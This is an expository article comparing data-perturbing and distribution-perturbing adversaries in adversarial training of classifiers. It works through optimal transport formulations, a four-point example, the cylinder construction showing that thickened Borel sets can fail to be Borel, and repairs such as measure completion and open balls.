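# Distribution-Perturbing and Data-Perturbing Adversaries in Supervised Classification

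## What are the two ways to model an adversary in classification?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an object to a photograph. In supervised learning, an algorithm picks the rule using labelled examples, and the usual aim is a rule that rarely errs on new inputs of the same kind. Neural networks do this well, but a small, well-chosen change to an input, even one a person would not notice, can alter the label they assign. Researchers call such a change an adversarial attack. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, mention stickers that defeat stop-sign recognition and glasses that defeat face recognition.

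The common defence is adversarial training, in which the learner minimises the largest error an imaginary adversary can cause, rather than the error on the unaltered data. The literature has two main models of what the adversary may do. A data-perturbing adversary moves each labelled input a short distance. A distribution-perturbing adversary replaces the whole distribution behind the data with a nearby one. Pydi and Jog (2019) compared the two under these names in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. The two models give the same answer on small examples, but in general the error rate under a data-perturbing adversary can be undefined, so several authors treat the distribution-perturbing adversary as the more rigorous model.

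### Classifiers and ordinary risk

Inputs are points of a space $\mathcal X$ with a distance $d$. A greyscale picture of a thousand pixels, for instance, is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. There are finitely many labels, $1,\dots,K$, and a probability distribution $\mu$ over pairs of an input and a label. It is convenient to split $\mu$ into one measure per class:

$$\mu_i(A)=\mu(A\times\{i\}),$$

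the probability that a random example has label $i$ and an input in the set $A$. These class measures are not probability distributions in their own right. If 30% of the examples are cats, the cat measure has total mass 0.3.

A hard classifier gives each input one label. A soft classifier gives it a probability for each label, so that $f(x)=(f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x))$, with non-negative entries that sum to one. Hard classifiers are the special case in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The loss on an example $(x,i)$ is $1-f_i(x)$, the probability that $f$ withholds from the true label. For a hard classifier this is 0 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong, hence the name 0–1 loss. The ordinary risk is the expected loss:

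$$R(f,\mu)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\int_{\mathcal X}\bigl(1-f_i(x)\bigr)\,d\mu_i(x).$$

Without an adversary, the Bayes classifier is optimal, even among soft classifiers. It picks the most probable label at each input.

*On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) lets the learner choose any soft classifier that satisfies a technical condition called Borel measurability. No real training procedure searches so large a class, but *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) explains that the lowest risk over this class is a lower bound on the risk for every smaller class, including neural networks. The drawback is that the large class also contains some very irregular functions.

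### Why integration needs measurable functions

The risk is an integral, and not every function has one. In a 2021 lecture at MIT, Casey Rodriguez explained why using Henri Lebesgue's idea of integration. To integrate a non-negative function, we divide its range of values into thin bands. For each band, we collect the inputs that the function maps into it and multiply the size of this set by the value at the bottom of the band. The sum of these products approximates the integral, and thinner bands improve the approximation. This works only if each set of inputs has a size.

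Some sets have no well-defined size. Rodriguez notes that no measure on all subsets of the real line can give every interval its length, add up over countably many disjoint pieces, and stay the same when a set is shifted. Mathematicians therefore choose in advance which sets to measure. The Borel sets are the smallest family that contains the open sets and is closed under complements and countable unions. They include intervals, single points, closed balls, and any set built from these in countably many such steps. A function is Borel measurable if, for every number $a$, the inputs at which it exceeds $a$ form a Borel set. The class measures $\mu_i$ are Borel measures, so they assign a mass only to Borel sets unless they are extended.

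The supremum (the least upper bound) of a sequence of Borel functions is Borel, because it exceeds a number $a$ exactly where at least one of the functions does, and a countable union of Borel sets is Borel. This argument doesn't work for an uncountable family, and an adversary who may move an input anywhere in a ball has uncountably many points to choose from.

### An adversary who moves each input

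Fix a number $\varepsilon>0$, the adversarial budget. The learner commits to a classifier $f$. An example $(x,i)$ arrives, and the adversary, who knows $f$ and sees both the input and its label, moves $x$ to the point within distance $\varepsilon$ where the loss is greatest. The label stays as it was. Averaging over the data gives the adversarial risk

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\int_{\mathcal X}\ \sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\bigl(1-f_i(x')\bigr)\,d\mu_i(x),$$

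and the learner's problem is to make it small:

$$\inf_{f}\ R_\varepsilon(f).$$

The formula uses a supremum instead of a maximum because the ball may contain no worst point. The loss at points in the ball can get arbitrarily close to a value without reaching it.

Because the supremum is inside the integral, the adversary solves a separate problem at each data point, and its choice at one point doesn't limit its choices at others. For a hard classifier, the supremum is 1 if some point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets a label other than $i$, and 0 otherwise, so $R_\varepsilon(f)$ is the probability that such a point exists for a random example. Even a classifier with no errors on clean data can have positive adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, observe that with two classes the risk can be zero only if the classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

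### An adversary who moves the distribution

The other adversary does not deal with examples one at a time. It swaps $\mu$ for a new distribution $\tilde\mu$ and pays a cost $C(\mu,\tilde\mu)$ for the change:

$$\inf_{f}\ \sup_{\tilde\mu}\ \bigl\{R(f,\tilde\mu)-C(\mu,\tilde\mu)\bigr\}.$$

This is a case of distributionally robust optimisation, which has long been used in finance and operations research to prepare for the worst distribution in some neighbourhood of the expected one. The supremum is now outside the integral, so for each candidate $\tilde\mu$, $R(f,\tilde\mu)$ is an ordinary risk, the integral of the unaltered loss of $f$ under a different distribution.

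The cost comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. Its basic object is the coupling, a joint distribution $\pi$ over pairs $(z,\tilde z)$ whose marginals are the two given distributions, here $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$. One can read a coupling as a shipping plan in which $\pi(A\times B)$ is the amount of mass that travels from $A$ to $B$. The condition on the marginals means that the plan collects exactly the mass that $\mu$ has in each place and delivers exactly what $\tilde\mu$ has there. A plan may split the mass at one point and send the parts to different destinations. Given a price $c(z,\tilde z)$ for moving one unit of mass from $z$ to $\tilde z$, the transport cost is the total for the cheapest plan:

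$$C(\mu,\tilde\mu)=\inf_{\pi}\int c(z,\tilde z)\,d\pi(z,\tilde z).$$

Here $z$ is a labelled example, so a plan could change labels as well as inputs. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) rule this out in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* by assigning infinite cost to any change of label, because in many applications slightly altering an input doesn't change its true label. For example, a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a few pixels are changed. They call this a modelling choice and leave other cost structures open.

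Under that choice, mass from class $i$ can only go to class $i$. Any plan of finite cost therefore splits into $K$ separate plans, one for each class, and the total cost is the sum of the class costs $C(\mu_i,\tilde\mu_i)$. The adversary can change what the examples in a class look like but not the class's total mass, because if $\mu_i$ and $\tilde\mu_i$ have different masses, no coupling between them exists and the cost is infinite by convention.

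### The 0–∞ cost

So far the distribution-perturbing adversary pays a price, while the data-perturbing adversary faces a limit. One particular price turns into a limit. Let moves of length at most $\varepsilon$ be free and all longer moves infinitely expensive:

$$c_\varepsilon(x,\tilde x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon,\\ \infty & \text{if } d(x,\tilde x)>\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

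The matching notion of distance between distributions is the ∞-Wasserstein distance,

$$W_\infty(\mu_i,\tilde\mu_i)=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,\tilde x)\sim\pi} d(x,\tilde x),$$

where the essential supremum is the length of the longest move in the plan, ignoring moves that carry no mass in total. It differs sharply from the more familiar 1-Wasserstein distance, which averages. Suppose all the mass sits at one point and the new distribution has one hundredth of it ten units away. The average move is 0.1 units long, but $W_\infty$ is 10.

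The cost acts as a limit on how far mass can move. A plan $\pi$ for class $i$ has infinite cost if it moves a positive amount of mass farther than $\varepsilon$, and zero cost otherwise. So $C(\mu_i,\tilde\mu_i)$ is zero when some plan keeps all moves within $\varepsilon$, and infinite when none does.

Such a plan exists exactly when $W_\infty(\mu_i,\tilde\mu_i)\le\varepsilon$. If the plan exists, the inequality follows because $W_\infty$ is an infimum over plans. The converse is harder because an infimum of $\varepsilon$ only guarantees plans whose longest moves are arbitrarily close to $\varepsilon$. Pydi and Jog proved it in 2019. They took a sequence of plans, the $n$-th with all its moves shorter than $\varepsilon+1/n$, and showed that the sequence is tight, meaning that no mass escapes to infinity along it. Prokhorov's theorem then gives a subsequence that converges to a limiting plan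 in which no mass travels farther than $\varepsilon$.

It remains to check that the adversary never accepts an infinite cost. It has no reason to, because by leaving $\mu$ alone it pays nothing and still gets the ordinary risk, which is at least zero. The penalty can therefore go, and the problem becomes

$$\inf_{f}\ \sup\bigl\{R(f,\tilde\mu)\ :\ W_\infty(\mu_i,\tilde\mu_i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every class } i\bigr\}.$$

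Under other cost functions, the adversary must weigh the extra loss against the cost of moving the data. With $c(x,\tilde x)=(d(x,\tilde x)/\varepsilon)^p$ for some $p>1$, which Kim and Kwon use for their statistical results, the adversary may move some mass well beyond $\varepsilon$ if the extra loss outweighs the transport cost. This adversary differs from the data-perturbing one, and the natural comparison is with the 0–∞ cost.

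### Both risks on four data points

Let the inputs be real numbers and the budget $\varepsilon=1$. There are four examples, each with probability ¼. Those at 0 and 2 have label 1, and those at 3 and 6 have label 2. A threshold classifier gives label 1 to inputs below $t$ and label 2 to all others.

With $t=2.5$, all four examples get the right label, so the ordinary risk is 0. With $t=3.5$, the example at 3 gets the wrong label, so the ordinary risk is ¼. For the data-perturbing adversary, we only need to check what lies within reach of each point.

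| Input | Label | Within reach | Worst loss, t = 2.5 | Worst loss, t = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 to 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 to 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial risk | | | ½ | ¼ |

The threshold that classifies clean data perfectly does worse under attack because it lies between two examples, one on each side, that the adversary can push across it.

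Pydi and Jog give a formula for hard classifiers with two classes that yields the same numbers more quickly. For each class, it expands by $\varepsilon$ the region where the classifier errs, then measures the mass of that class inside. For $t=2.5$, the classifier errs on class 1 from 2.5 upwards, and this region expands to 1.5 upwards, which includes the example at 2. The classifier errs on class 2 below 2.5, and this region expands to everything below 3.5, which includes the example at 3. Each of these examples has mass ¼, so the total is ½.

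With the 0–∞ cost and $t=2.5$, the distribution-perturbing adversary also achieves a risk of ½. The measure for class 1 has mass ¼ at 0 and mass ¼ at 2. A replacement $\tilde\mu_1$ satisfies $W_\infty(\mu_1,\tilde\mu_1)\le 1$ exactly when one can divide it into two parts of mass ¼, one between −1 and 1 and the other between 1 and 3. The first part cannot reach the error region. The second can contribute at most ¼, which the adversary achieves by moving all the mass at 2 to 3. In class 2, the mass at 6 cannot reach the error region, but the mass at 3 contributes ¼ if it moves to 2. The transport cost of these moves is zero. For $t=3.5$, the same reasoning gives a risk of ¼, because no mass in class 1 can reach 3.5 and the class 2 mass at 3 is already on the wrong side.

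Unlike the data-perturbing adversary, the distribution-perturbing adversary can split a lump. It could leave half of the lump at 2 in place and send the other half to 3, but this lowers the contribution from ¼ to ⅛. Splitting a lump produces a weighted average of the losses within reach, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Sending the lump at 0 to 2.5 or changing a label would raise the risk by ¼, but either move has infinite cost.

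No classifier, soft or hard, does better than the threshold $t=3.5$. Either adversary can move the lumps at 2 and 3 to 2.5, where equal masses of the two classes become indistinguishable. Whatever probabilities $f$ gives there, the losses $1-f_1(2.5)$ and $1-f_2(2.5)$ add up to 1, so the risk is at least ¼.

### The claim that the distributional form is more rigorous

With only four points, every integral is a finite sum, so measurability is not a concern. But when $\mu$ is spread over a continuum and $f$ can be any Borel measurable classifier, the data-perturbing risk $R_\varepsilon(f)$ may be undefined. It is the integral of the function that maps $x$ to the worst loss within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and that function may not be Borel measurable.

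García Trillos and colleagues concluded from this in 2022 that the distributional form is "more adequate" for rigorous analysis and that, apart from some technical details, it encompasses the data-perturbing form. In their 2023 paper, García Trillos and colleagues went further, arguing that the data-perturbing problem as written above is "not well-formulated", whereas the distributional problem is well-defined because each of its terms is the integral of a Borel measurable function against a Borel measure. Kim and Kwon likewise wrote in September 2026 that the data-perturbing framework "lacks mathematical rigor", and they built their statistical theory on the distributional model.

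These three judgements are not independent, because Jakwang Kim is an author of all three papers and the 2026 paper cites earlier work for the criticism without arguing it afresh. The criticism is also narrower than the word "framework" suggests. In 2023, García Trillos and colleagues fault the version in which the adversary may move an input by exactly $\varepsilon$ and the integral uses ordinary Borel measures. They regard the data-perturbing problem as already well formulated if all moves must be strictly shorter than $\varepsilon$. Kim and Kwon describe the two problems as equivalent under the 0–∞ cost, with the same optimal value and a classifier that is optimal for both.

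## Why can the risk under a data-perturbing adversary be undefined?

For the 0–1 loss, whether the worst loss within distance $\varepsilon$ is a Borel function comes down to a question about sets.

### From worst losses to thickened sets

Recall that the adversarial risk of a hard classifier is the mass of each class in its own error region, expanded by $\varepsilon$. If $A$ is the error region for one class, the expanded, or thickened, set consists of all inputs whose closed ball of radius $\varepsilon$ meets $A$:

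$$A^{\oplus\varepsilon}=\bigcup_{a\in A}\{x : d(x,a)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The risk is defined if these thickened sets are Borel. This condition also matters for soft classifiers, because the worst loss exceeds a number $t$ exactly on the thickening of the set where the original loss exceeds $t$, as Pydi and Jog show.

The formula is a union of uncountably many balls, and an uncountable union of Borel sets can be any set, since every set is the union of its points. Thickening is more constrained because it takes a union of balls rather than of single points, so one might hope to prove that it preserves Borel sets by following the steps that build them. In Euclidean space, thickening turns open sets into open sets and closed sets into closed sets. Thickening a countable union gives the same set as thickening each piece and then taking the union.

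The proof fails at intersections because the thickening of an intersection lies inside the intersection of the thickenings but can be smaller. For example, let $\varepsilon=1$ and take the sets $\{0\}$ and $\{2\}$ on the line. Their intersection is empty, so its thickening is empty too, but the two thickened sets share the point 1.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, point to an older result of Paul Erdős and Arthur Stone that adding every point of one Borel set to every point of another can produce a set that is not Borel. Thickening a set adds a closed ball to it in this way. But a ball is much simpler than a general Borel set, so the result does not settle whether thickening a Borel set can produce a non-Borel one.

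### Borel sets with non-Borel projections

The counterexample starts from a related operation, projection. The projection of a set in the plane onto the first axis consists of all $x$ for which some point $(x,t)$ lies in the set. In 1905 Lebesgue assumed that the projection of a Borel set is Borel. His argument relied on swapping the order of projection and intersection, the same step that fails for thickening. About a decade later, Mikhail Suslin found the mistake and showed that some Borel sets in the plane have projections that are not Borel.

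A version of Cantor's diagonal argument proves this. The argument is easiest for infinite sequences of positive integers, which correspond one to one with the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 through continued fractions. Any open set of pairs of sequences is a countable union of basic open sets, each of which fixes finitely many terms. We can number the basic sets, including the empty set. A sequence $c$ can then list the numbers of the basic sets that make up an open set, so it also encodes that set's complement, the closed set $F_c$. Projecting $F_c$ onto the first coordinate gives a set $P_c$. By a classical theorem, every Borel set of sequences equals $P_c$ for some $c$.

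Let $D$ be the set of all sequences $c$ that belong to their own $P_c$. This set is the projection of a closed set, namely the set of pairs $(c,t)$ that lie in $F_c$. If $D$ were Borel, its complement would also be Borel and would therefore equal $P_c$ for some $c$. By the definition of $D$, this $c$ is in $D$ exactly when it is in $P_c$. But $P_c$ is the complement of $D$, which is a contradiction, so $D$ is not Borel.

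When we translate the argument back into numbers, we get a Borel set $B$ in the unit square whose projection $N$ is not Borel. The set $B$ is a countable intersection of open sets, so it is only one step more complicated than an open set.

An analytic set is a continuous image of a Borel set. Projection is continuous, so $N$ is analytic. If $A$ is Borel, the thickened set $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ is also analytic, because it is the projection of the Borel set of pairs $(x,a)$ with $a\in A$ and $d(x,a)\le\varepsilon$. The thickened set may not be Borel, but it can still be assigned a measure, because every finite Borel measure extends to the analytic sets, and one of the repairs depends on this extension.

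### The counterexample on a cylinder

It remains to turn a projection into a thickening. Projection gathers all the points $(x,t)$ with the same $x$, however far apart they are. A ball can do the same if those points are first bent into an arc around its centre. Send each point of the square to a cylinder of radius $\varepsilon$ in three-dimensional space:

$$\varphi(x,t)=(x,\ \varepsilon\cos t,\ \varepsilon\sin t),\qquad A=\varphi(B).$$

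The angle $t$ runs from 0 to 1 radian, which is less than a full turn, so no two points of the square map to the same point. The map is continuous, its image is a closed subset of the cylinder, and its inverse on that image is also continuous. It therefore maps the Borel set $B$ to a Borel set $A$.

Consider a point $(x,0,0)$ on the cylinder's axis. Its distance from $\varphi(x',t)$ is

$$\sqrt{(x-x')^2+\varepsilon^2},$$

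which is at least $\varepsilon$, with equality only when $x'=x$. The closed ball around the axis point therefore meets $A$ exactly when $B$ contains a point $(x,t)$ for some $t$, in other words when $x\in N$. On the axis, the thickened set is a copy of $N$. If $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ were Borel, its intersection with the axis would be Borel, and so would $N$. Hence $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ is not Borel.

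Now suppose a classifier assigns label 2 to the points of $A$ and label 1 to everything else, and the examples of class 1 are spread evenly along the axis from $x=0$ to $x=1$. The classifier makes no errors on these examples, because every point of $A$ is at distance $\varepsilon$ from the axis. Under attack, it errs on the examples whose first coordinate lies in $N$. The class measure $\mu_1$ is a Borel measure and is not defined on that set, so the adversarial risk is undefined.

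The risk is still undefined if the data do not lie on the axis of such a cylinder, as real data would be unlikely to. The formula uses the mass of the entire thickened set, which is not Borel, so the expression is undefined for every Borel measure, including one with a smooth density, unless the measure is extended.

### Published versions, and the role of dimension

The cylinder example is older than the work on adversarial risk. Luiro, Parviainen and Saksman (2012), in *On the existence and uniqueness of p-harmonious functions*, studied a game in which a token moves within a ball around its current position, with each move made by one of two players or by chance, selected at random. The value of the game at a point depends on its largest and smallest values in the ball around that point, so they needed those extremes to be Borel functions of the point. They credit Tapani Hyttinen with the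 example and give it as their reason for using open balls, which avoid the problem.

Pydi and Jog adapted it to classification. Their lemma states that for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a Borel set whose thickening is not Borel. Their proof uses half a cylinder, with the map

$$(x_1,x_2,x_3)\mapsto\Bigl(x_1,\ x_2,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon^2-x_2^2}\Bigr).$$

This map is a homeomorphism, meaning a continuous map with a continuous inverse, from the flat square $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^2$ onto the half-cylinder. They describe it as a homeomorphism of three-dimensional space, which is incorrect because it ignores $x_3$ and has no real value when $|x_2|>\varepsilon$. The proof needs only the homeomorphism onto the half-cylinder, so its conclusion still holds in three dimensions.

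A bigger problem is that the lemma is false as stated. Pydi and Jog let $\mathcal X$ be any Polish space (a complete metric space with a countable dense subset), which includes the real line, and the lemma fails there. On the line, thickening $A$ produces the union of the closed intervals $[a-\varepsilon,a+\varepsilon]$ for $a \in A$. The union $U$ of the corresponding open intervals is open. Any point of the thickened set outside $U$ must be an endpoint of one of the disjoint open intervals that make up $U$, and there are only countably many such endpoints. The thickened set is therefore an open set plus countably many points, which is Borel. This holds for every $A$, even one that is not Borel.

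Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, credit Pydi and Jog with a counterexample in every dimension above one, including the plane. The proof is for three dimensions and extends to higher ones by setting the extra coordinates to zero. It can't be extended to the plane with the ordinary Euclidean distance, because there thickening a Borel set always gives a Borel set.

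To see this, note that thickening again produces an open set plus some points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from $A$. Suppose one of these extra points has three nearest points in the closure of $A$. The three lie on a circle centred at the extra point, so they form a triangle. Each corner is at least as close to its own centre as to any other, so the perpendicular bisector between two centres separates their triangles. The plane has room for only countably many triangles that don't overlap, so there are only countably many such extra points. All the others have at most two nearest points, so a theorem of Nikolai Lusin and Pyotr Novikov applies. It says that the projection of a Borel set is Borel if only countably many points of the set lie above each point of the projection. In three dimensions, each point of a line can have a whole arc of points at the same distance from it, and the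 cylinder construction uses this.

For this set and these data, the problem on the axis arises only when the budget exactly equals the cylinder's radius. If the budget is slightly smaller, no point on the axis can reach $A$. If it is 1% larger, a point on the axis can also reach wrapped points up to about $0.14\varepsilon$ away along the axis. The reachable part of the axis is then a one-dimensional thickening of $N$, and this thickening is Borel by the argument for the line. However, for every budget there is some set that causes the problem.

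### Badly chosen perturbation sets

In much of learning theory, the adversary chooses a replacement for $x$ from an arbitrary set $\mathcal U(x)$ instead of a ball, which makes it far easier to produce an undefined risk. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) gives an example on the real line where the classifier is just a threshold at 1. The inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 2, and $M$ is a non-Borel subset of the interval from 0 to 1. The adversary may move any $x$ in $M$ to $x+1$, across the threshold, but must leave all other inputs where they are. It can therefore change the label of exactly the points in $M$.

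Each $\mathcal U(x)$ in this example has at most one element, so the irregularity comes from the rule that assigns sets to inputs. Ashtiani and colleagues show that the risk can still be undefined when every $\mathcal U(x)$ must be an open interval containing $x$. They let the point 1 and the inputs in $M$ move anywhere between 0 and 2, and confine every other input to a short interval on its own side of the threshold. The set of vulnerable inputs is then $M \cup \{1\}$, which is still not a Borel set.

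This failure can be worse than the one on the cylinder, where the thickened set is analytic and an extended measure can assign it a mass. Here, $M$ may have no length even after the usual completion of the measure, and the risk then stays undefined. The example has little bearing on ordinary adversarial training, because someone has to build the irregular set into the adversary's rules by hand. Ashtiani and colleagues rule it out by requiring that the set of points reachable from each $x$ be open, and that $x$ can reach $z$ exactly when $z$ can reach $x$. Their second example breaks this symmetry because the adversary can move a point of $M$ to 1.5 but cannot move 1.5 back.

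### Why continuous networks are safe

None of this affects the risk of an ordinary neural network on Euclidean space. A network with continuous activation functions computes a continuous function, and so do the usual formulas that turn its outputs into probabilities and a loss. Let $g$ be the resulting loss for one class, and let

$$S(x)=\max_{\|h\|\le\varepsilon} g(x+h).$$

This is a maximum because a continuous function on a closed, bounded ball reaches its largest value. On a slightly larger ball, $g$ is uniformly continuous. So for any $\eta>0$, if $x'$ is close enough to $x$, then $g(x'+h)$ differs from $g(x+h)$ by less than $\eta$ for every permitted move $h$. The two maxima then differ by at most $\eta$, so $S$ is continuous and therefore Borel.

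The network's output label is not continuous, since it jumps at the decision boundary, but its adversarial risk is also well defined. Suppose the network picks the label with the highest score and breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered label. It errs on class $i$ where an earlier label scores at least as high as $i$ or a later label scores strictly higher. This region is a finite union of closed and open sets. Thickening keeps the closed sets closed and the open sets open, so the thickened region is Borel.

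The risk is also defined when training on a finite sample, because it is then a finite sum, as in the earlier example with four data points. An engineer who trains a network against small perturbations will therefore not encounter the problem with the cylinder. Pydi and Jog acknowledge that neglecting the issue may be harmless in applied research.

### Why the problem matters for theory

Theorists can't always restrict themselves to continuous networks, because they want to know the lowest risk that any classifier could achieve, and whether some classifier achieves it. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) still optimises over all Borel measurable soft classifiers, for losses that include cross-entropy, the most common in practice. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy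 in adversarial training* (2026) bounds the discrepancy between an optimal robust classifier and the Bayes classifier by a multiple of $\sqrt\varepsilon$, when there are two classes and the Bayes classifier is sufficiently regular. This bound presupposes that an optimal robust classifier exists.

To prove existence, one usually takes a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the infimum and looks for a limit. Awasthi and colleagues do this with sets $A_n$, the regions that receive one of two labels. Their limit is the set of points that belong to infinitely many of the $A_n$ in a suitable subsequence:

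$$\limsup_{n} A_n=\bigcap_{m\ge1}\ \bigcup_{n\ge m}A_n .$$

Even if every $A_n$ is open, this limit is only a countable intersection of open sets, as is the set on the cylinder. A shrinking sequence of open regions, each with a well-defined adversarial risk, can therefore have a limit whose risk is undefined. This does not show that minimising sequences lead to such sets, but a proof has to deal with the possibility.

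Some proofs also thicken a set more than once. Awasthi and colleagues improve a classifier by shrinking its region, which amounts to thickening the complement, and then thickening what remains. The first step can turn a Borel set into a non-Borel one, so a result that covers only Borel sets is not enough for the second step.

The distributional model does not avoid the closed-ball supremum altogether. Its risk is well-defined for any Borel classifier, but someone still has to produce an optimal classifier that is Borel. For the 0–1 loss, García Trillos and García Trillos recall a formula that builds one from functions $g_i$, one per class, which solve a companion optimisation problem. With the 0–∞ cost, the formula becomes

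$$f_i^*(\tilde x)=\max\Bigl\{\ \sup_{d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon} g_i(x),\ 0\Bigr\},$$

where $x$ ranges over the support of $\mu_i$. This is the same operation that causes trouble for the data-perturbing adversary. García Trillos and García Trillos note that $f^*$ is automatically Borel when the transport cost is continuous, but that the 0–∞ cost needs more care. In their theorem for general losses, they simply assume that the optimal classifier is Borel.

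Neglecting measurability has caused at least one documented mistake. Awasthi and colleagues state that the original version of their paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, contained an error about the measurability of thickened sets in arbitrary metric spaces. They corrected it in the extended version, where their main existence theorem is for Euclidean space and uses a larger family of measurable sets than the Borel sets. Pydi and Jog claim more broadly that neglect of measurability and vague definitions of the adversary's and learner's options "led to incorrect proofs and insufficient assumptions" in some theoretical works, but they don't name any of these works alongside this claim.

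## How can the data-perturbing definition be repaired?

The adversarial risk is undefined when it depends on the class measure of a thickened set that is not Borel. One remedy is to extend the measure to more sets. Others change which points the adversary can reach, so that the thickened set is always Borel, or restrict the classifiers or the data. These remedies usually give the same risk, but they differ in some very simple cases.

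### Completing the measure

Let $\nu$ be a finite Borel measure, and suppose a set $E$ lies between two Borel sets of equal mass:

$$L\subseteq E\subseteq U,\qquad \nu(U\setminus L)=0.$$

The only mass that makes sense for $E$ is $\nu(L)=\nu(U)$. The completion of $\nu$ assigns this mass to every such $E$ and leaves the masses of Borel sets unchanged. A set is universally measurable if such a pair $L$, $U$ exists for every finite Borel measure, where the pair may depend on the measure.

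Analytic sets are universally measurable. The proof uses the classical fact that any non-empty analytic set $E$ is a continuous image of the space of sequences of positive integers. The outer mass of $E$ is the least mass of a Borel set containing it. Let $\eta$ be any positive number. If we cap the first term of the sequences at $n_1$, their image grows towards $E$ as $n_1$ increases, so a large enough cap loses less than $\eta/2$ of the outer mass. We then cap the second term so that the further loss is less than $\eta/4$, and so on. The sequences that respect every cap form a compact set, so their image is a compact subset of $E$, and one can check that it still has all but $\eta$ of the outer mass. Since $\eta$ was arbitrary, $E$ contains Borel sets whose mass is as close as we like to its outer mass.

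Thickening a Borel set gives an analytic set, so Pydi and Jog conclude that the closed-ball risk of any Borel decision region is well defined once the class measures are completed. They extend this to general losses using upper semi-analytic functions, whose values exceed $t$ on an analytic set for every number $t$. Every Borel function is upper semi-analytic, and taking the worst value over closed balls preserves this property. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* for two-class problems on spaces where closed balls are compact.

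García Trillos and colleagues use this repair to state their closed-ball model. The classifiers remain Borel, and only the measures change, from $\mu_i$ to their extensions $\bar\mu_i$:

$$\inf_{f}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\int_{\mathcal X}\ \sup_{d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon}\bigl(1-f_i(\tilde x)\bigr)\,d\bar\mu_i(x).$$

In the cylinder example, the vulnerable points on the axis form a copy of the analytic set $N$. This set has a length even though it is not Borel, so the adversary causes an error on a fraction of the class 1 examples equal to its length. The extension does not change any risk that was already defined.

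This makes proofs harder, because one can no longer assume that the integrand is Borel. In their 2023 preprint, García Trillos and colleagues call the universally measurable sets "cumbersome machinery" and count it as an advantage that their optimal classifiers are Borel, but they still need these sets to define the closed-ball risk.

### Classifiers that are not Borel

Some proofs ask for more than this. Recall that Awasthi and colleagues shrink a decision region and then thicken what remains. Shrinking a Borel region leaves the complement of an analytic set. Such a complement is universally measurable, but it need not be analytic, so the argument above doesn't cover the second step. Awasthi and colleagues therefore allow every universally measurable set as a decision region, and they state a theorem that thickening such a set in Euclidean space gives another one. Frank and Niles-Weed state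 the version for functions. If $f$ is universally measurable, then so is

$$S_\varepsilon f(x)=\sup_{\|h\|\le\varepsilon} f(x+h).$$

With these theorems, one could thicken sets and take complements as often as necessary without leaving the family.

However, the standard axioms of set theory do not imply either theorem in three or more dimensions with the Euclidean distance. In 1938 Kurt Gödel announced that the axioms, if consistent, do not rule out a set $C$ in the plane that is the complement of an analytic set but whose projection onto a line is not Lebesgue measurable, so even the completion of ordinary length assigns the projection no value. We can take $C$ to lie in the unit square and wrap it around the cylinder in place of the Borel set $B$. The wrapped set is again the complement of an analytic set, so it is universally measurable. Its thickening meets the axis in a copy of the projection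 of $C$. If the class 1 examples are spread evenly along the axis, the completed measure assigns the thickened set no value, and the risk is undefined.

Borel classifiers are unaffected, because their thickened regions are analytic. The gap matters for results that involve optimising over all universally measurable classifiers, or thickening more than once, unless another assumption rules it out. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, García Trillos and colleagues remark that a larger class of classifiers would require extending the measures, and then extending the extensions, except in Euclidean space. The wrapped set shows that this exception can fail in three or more dimensions.

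*The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) states the theorem about functions with a strict inequality, $\|h\|<\varepsilon$, although its risk uses $\le$. The strict version is true, but for a much simpler reason that doesn't involve universal measurability.

### Open balls

Suppose the adversary may only make moves strictly shorter than $\varepsilon$. Let $g$ be the loss for one class, and let $B_\varepsilon(x')$ be the open ball around $x'$. The worst loss at $x$ exceeds a number $t$ exactly when some point $x'$ with $g(x')>t$ is less than $\varepsilon$ away, so

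$$\Bigl\{x:\ \sup_{d(x,x')<\varepsilon} g(x')>t\Bigr\}=\bigcup_{x'\,:\,g(x')>t}B_\varepsilon(x').$$

Any union of open sets, even an uncountable one, is open, so the worst loss is Borel and can be integrated against the original measures $\mu_i$. The argument works for any $g$, measurable or not.

Repeatedly thickening and shrinking a set, in any order, also gives a Borel set. Thickening any set by open balls gives an open set, and shrinking any set gives the complement of an open set, which is closed.

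Rachel Morris, Ryan Murray and Kerrek Stinson chose this model in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* because it greatly simplifies questions of measurability. Their proofs rely on this simplification when they shrink an optimal region by $\varepsilon$, thicken it by $\varepsilon$, and use the fact that the result is still optimal. The same two steps led Awasthi and colleagues to the universally measurable sets, but with open balls the steps require no measure theory.

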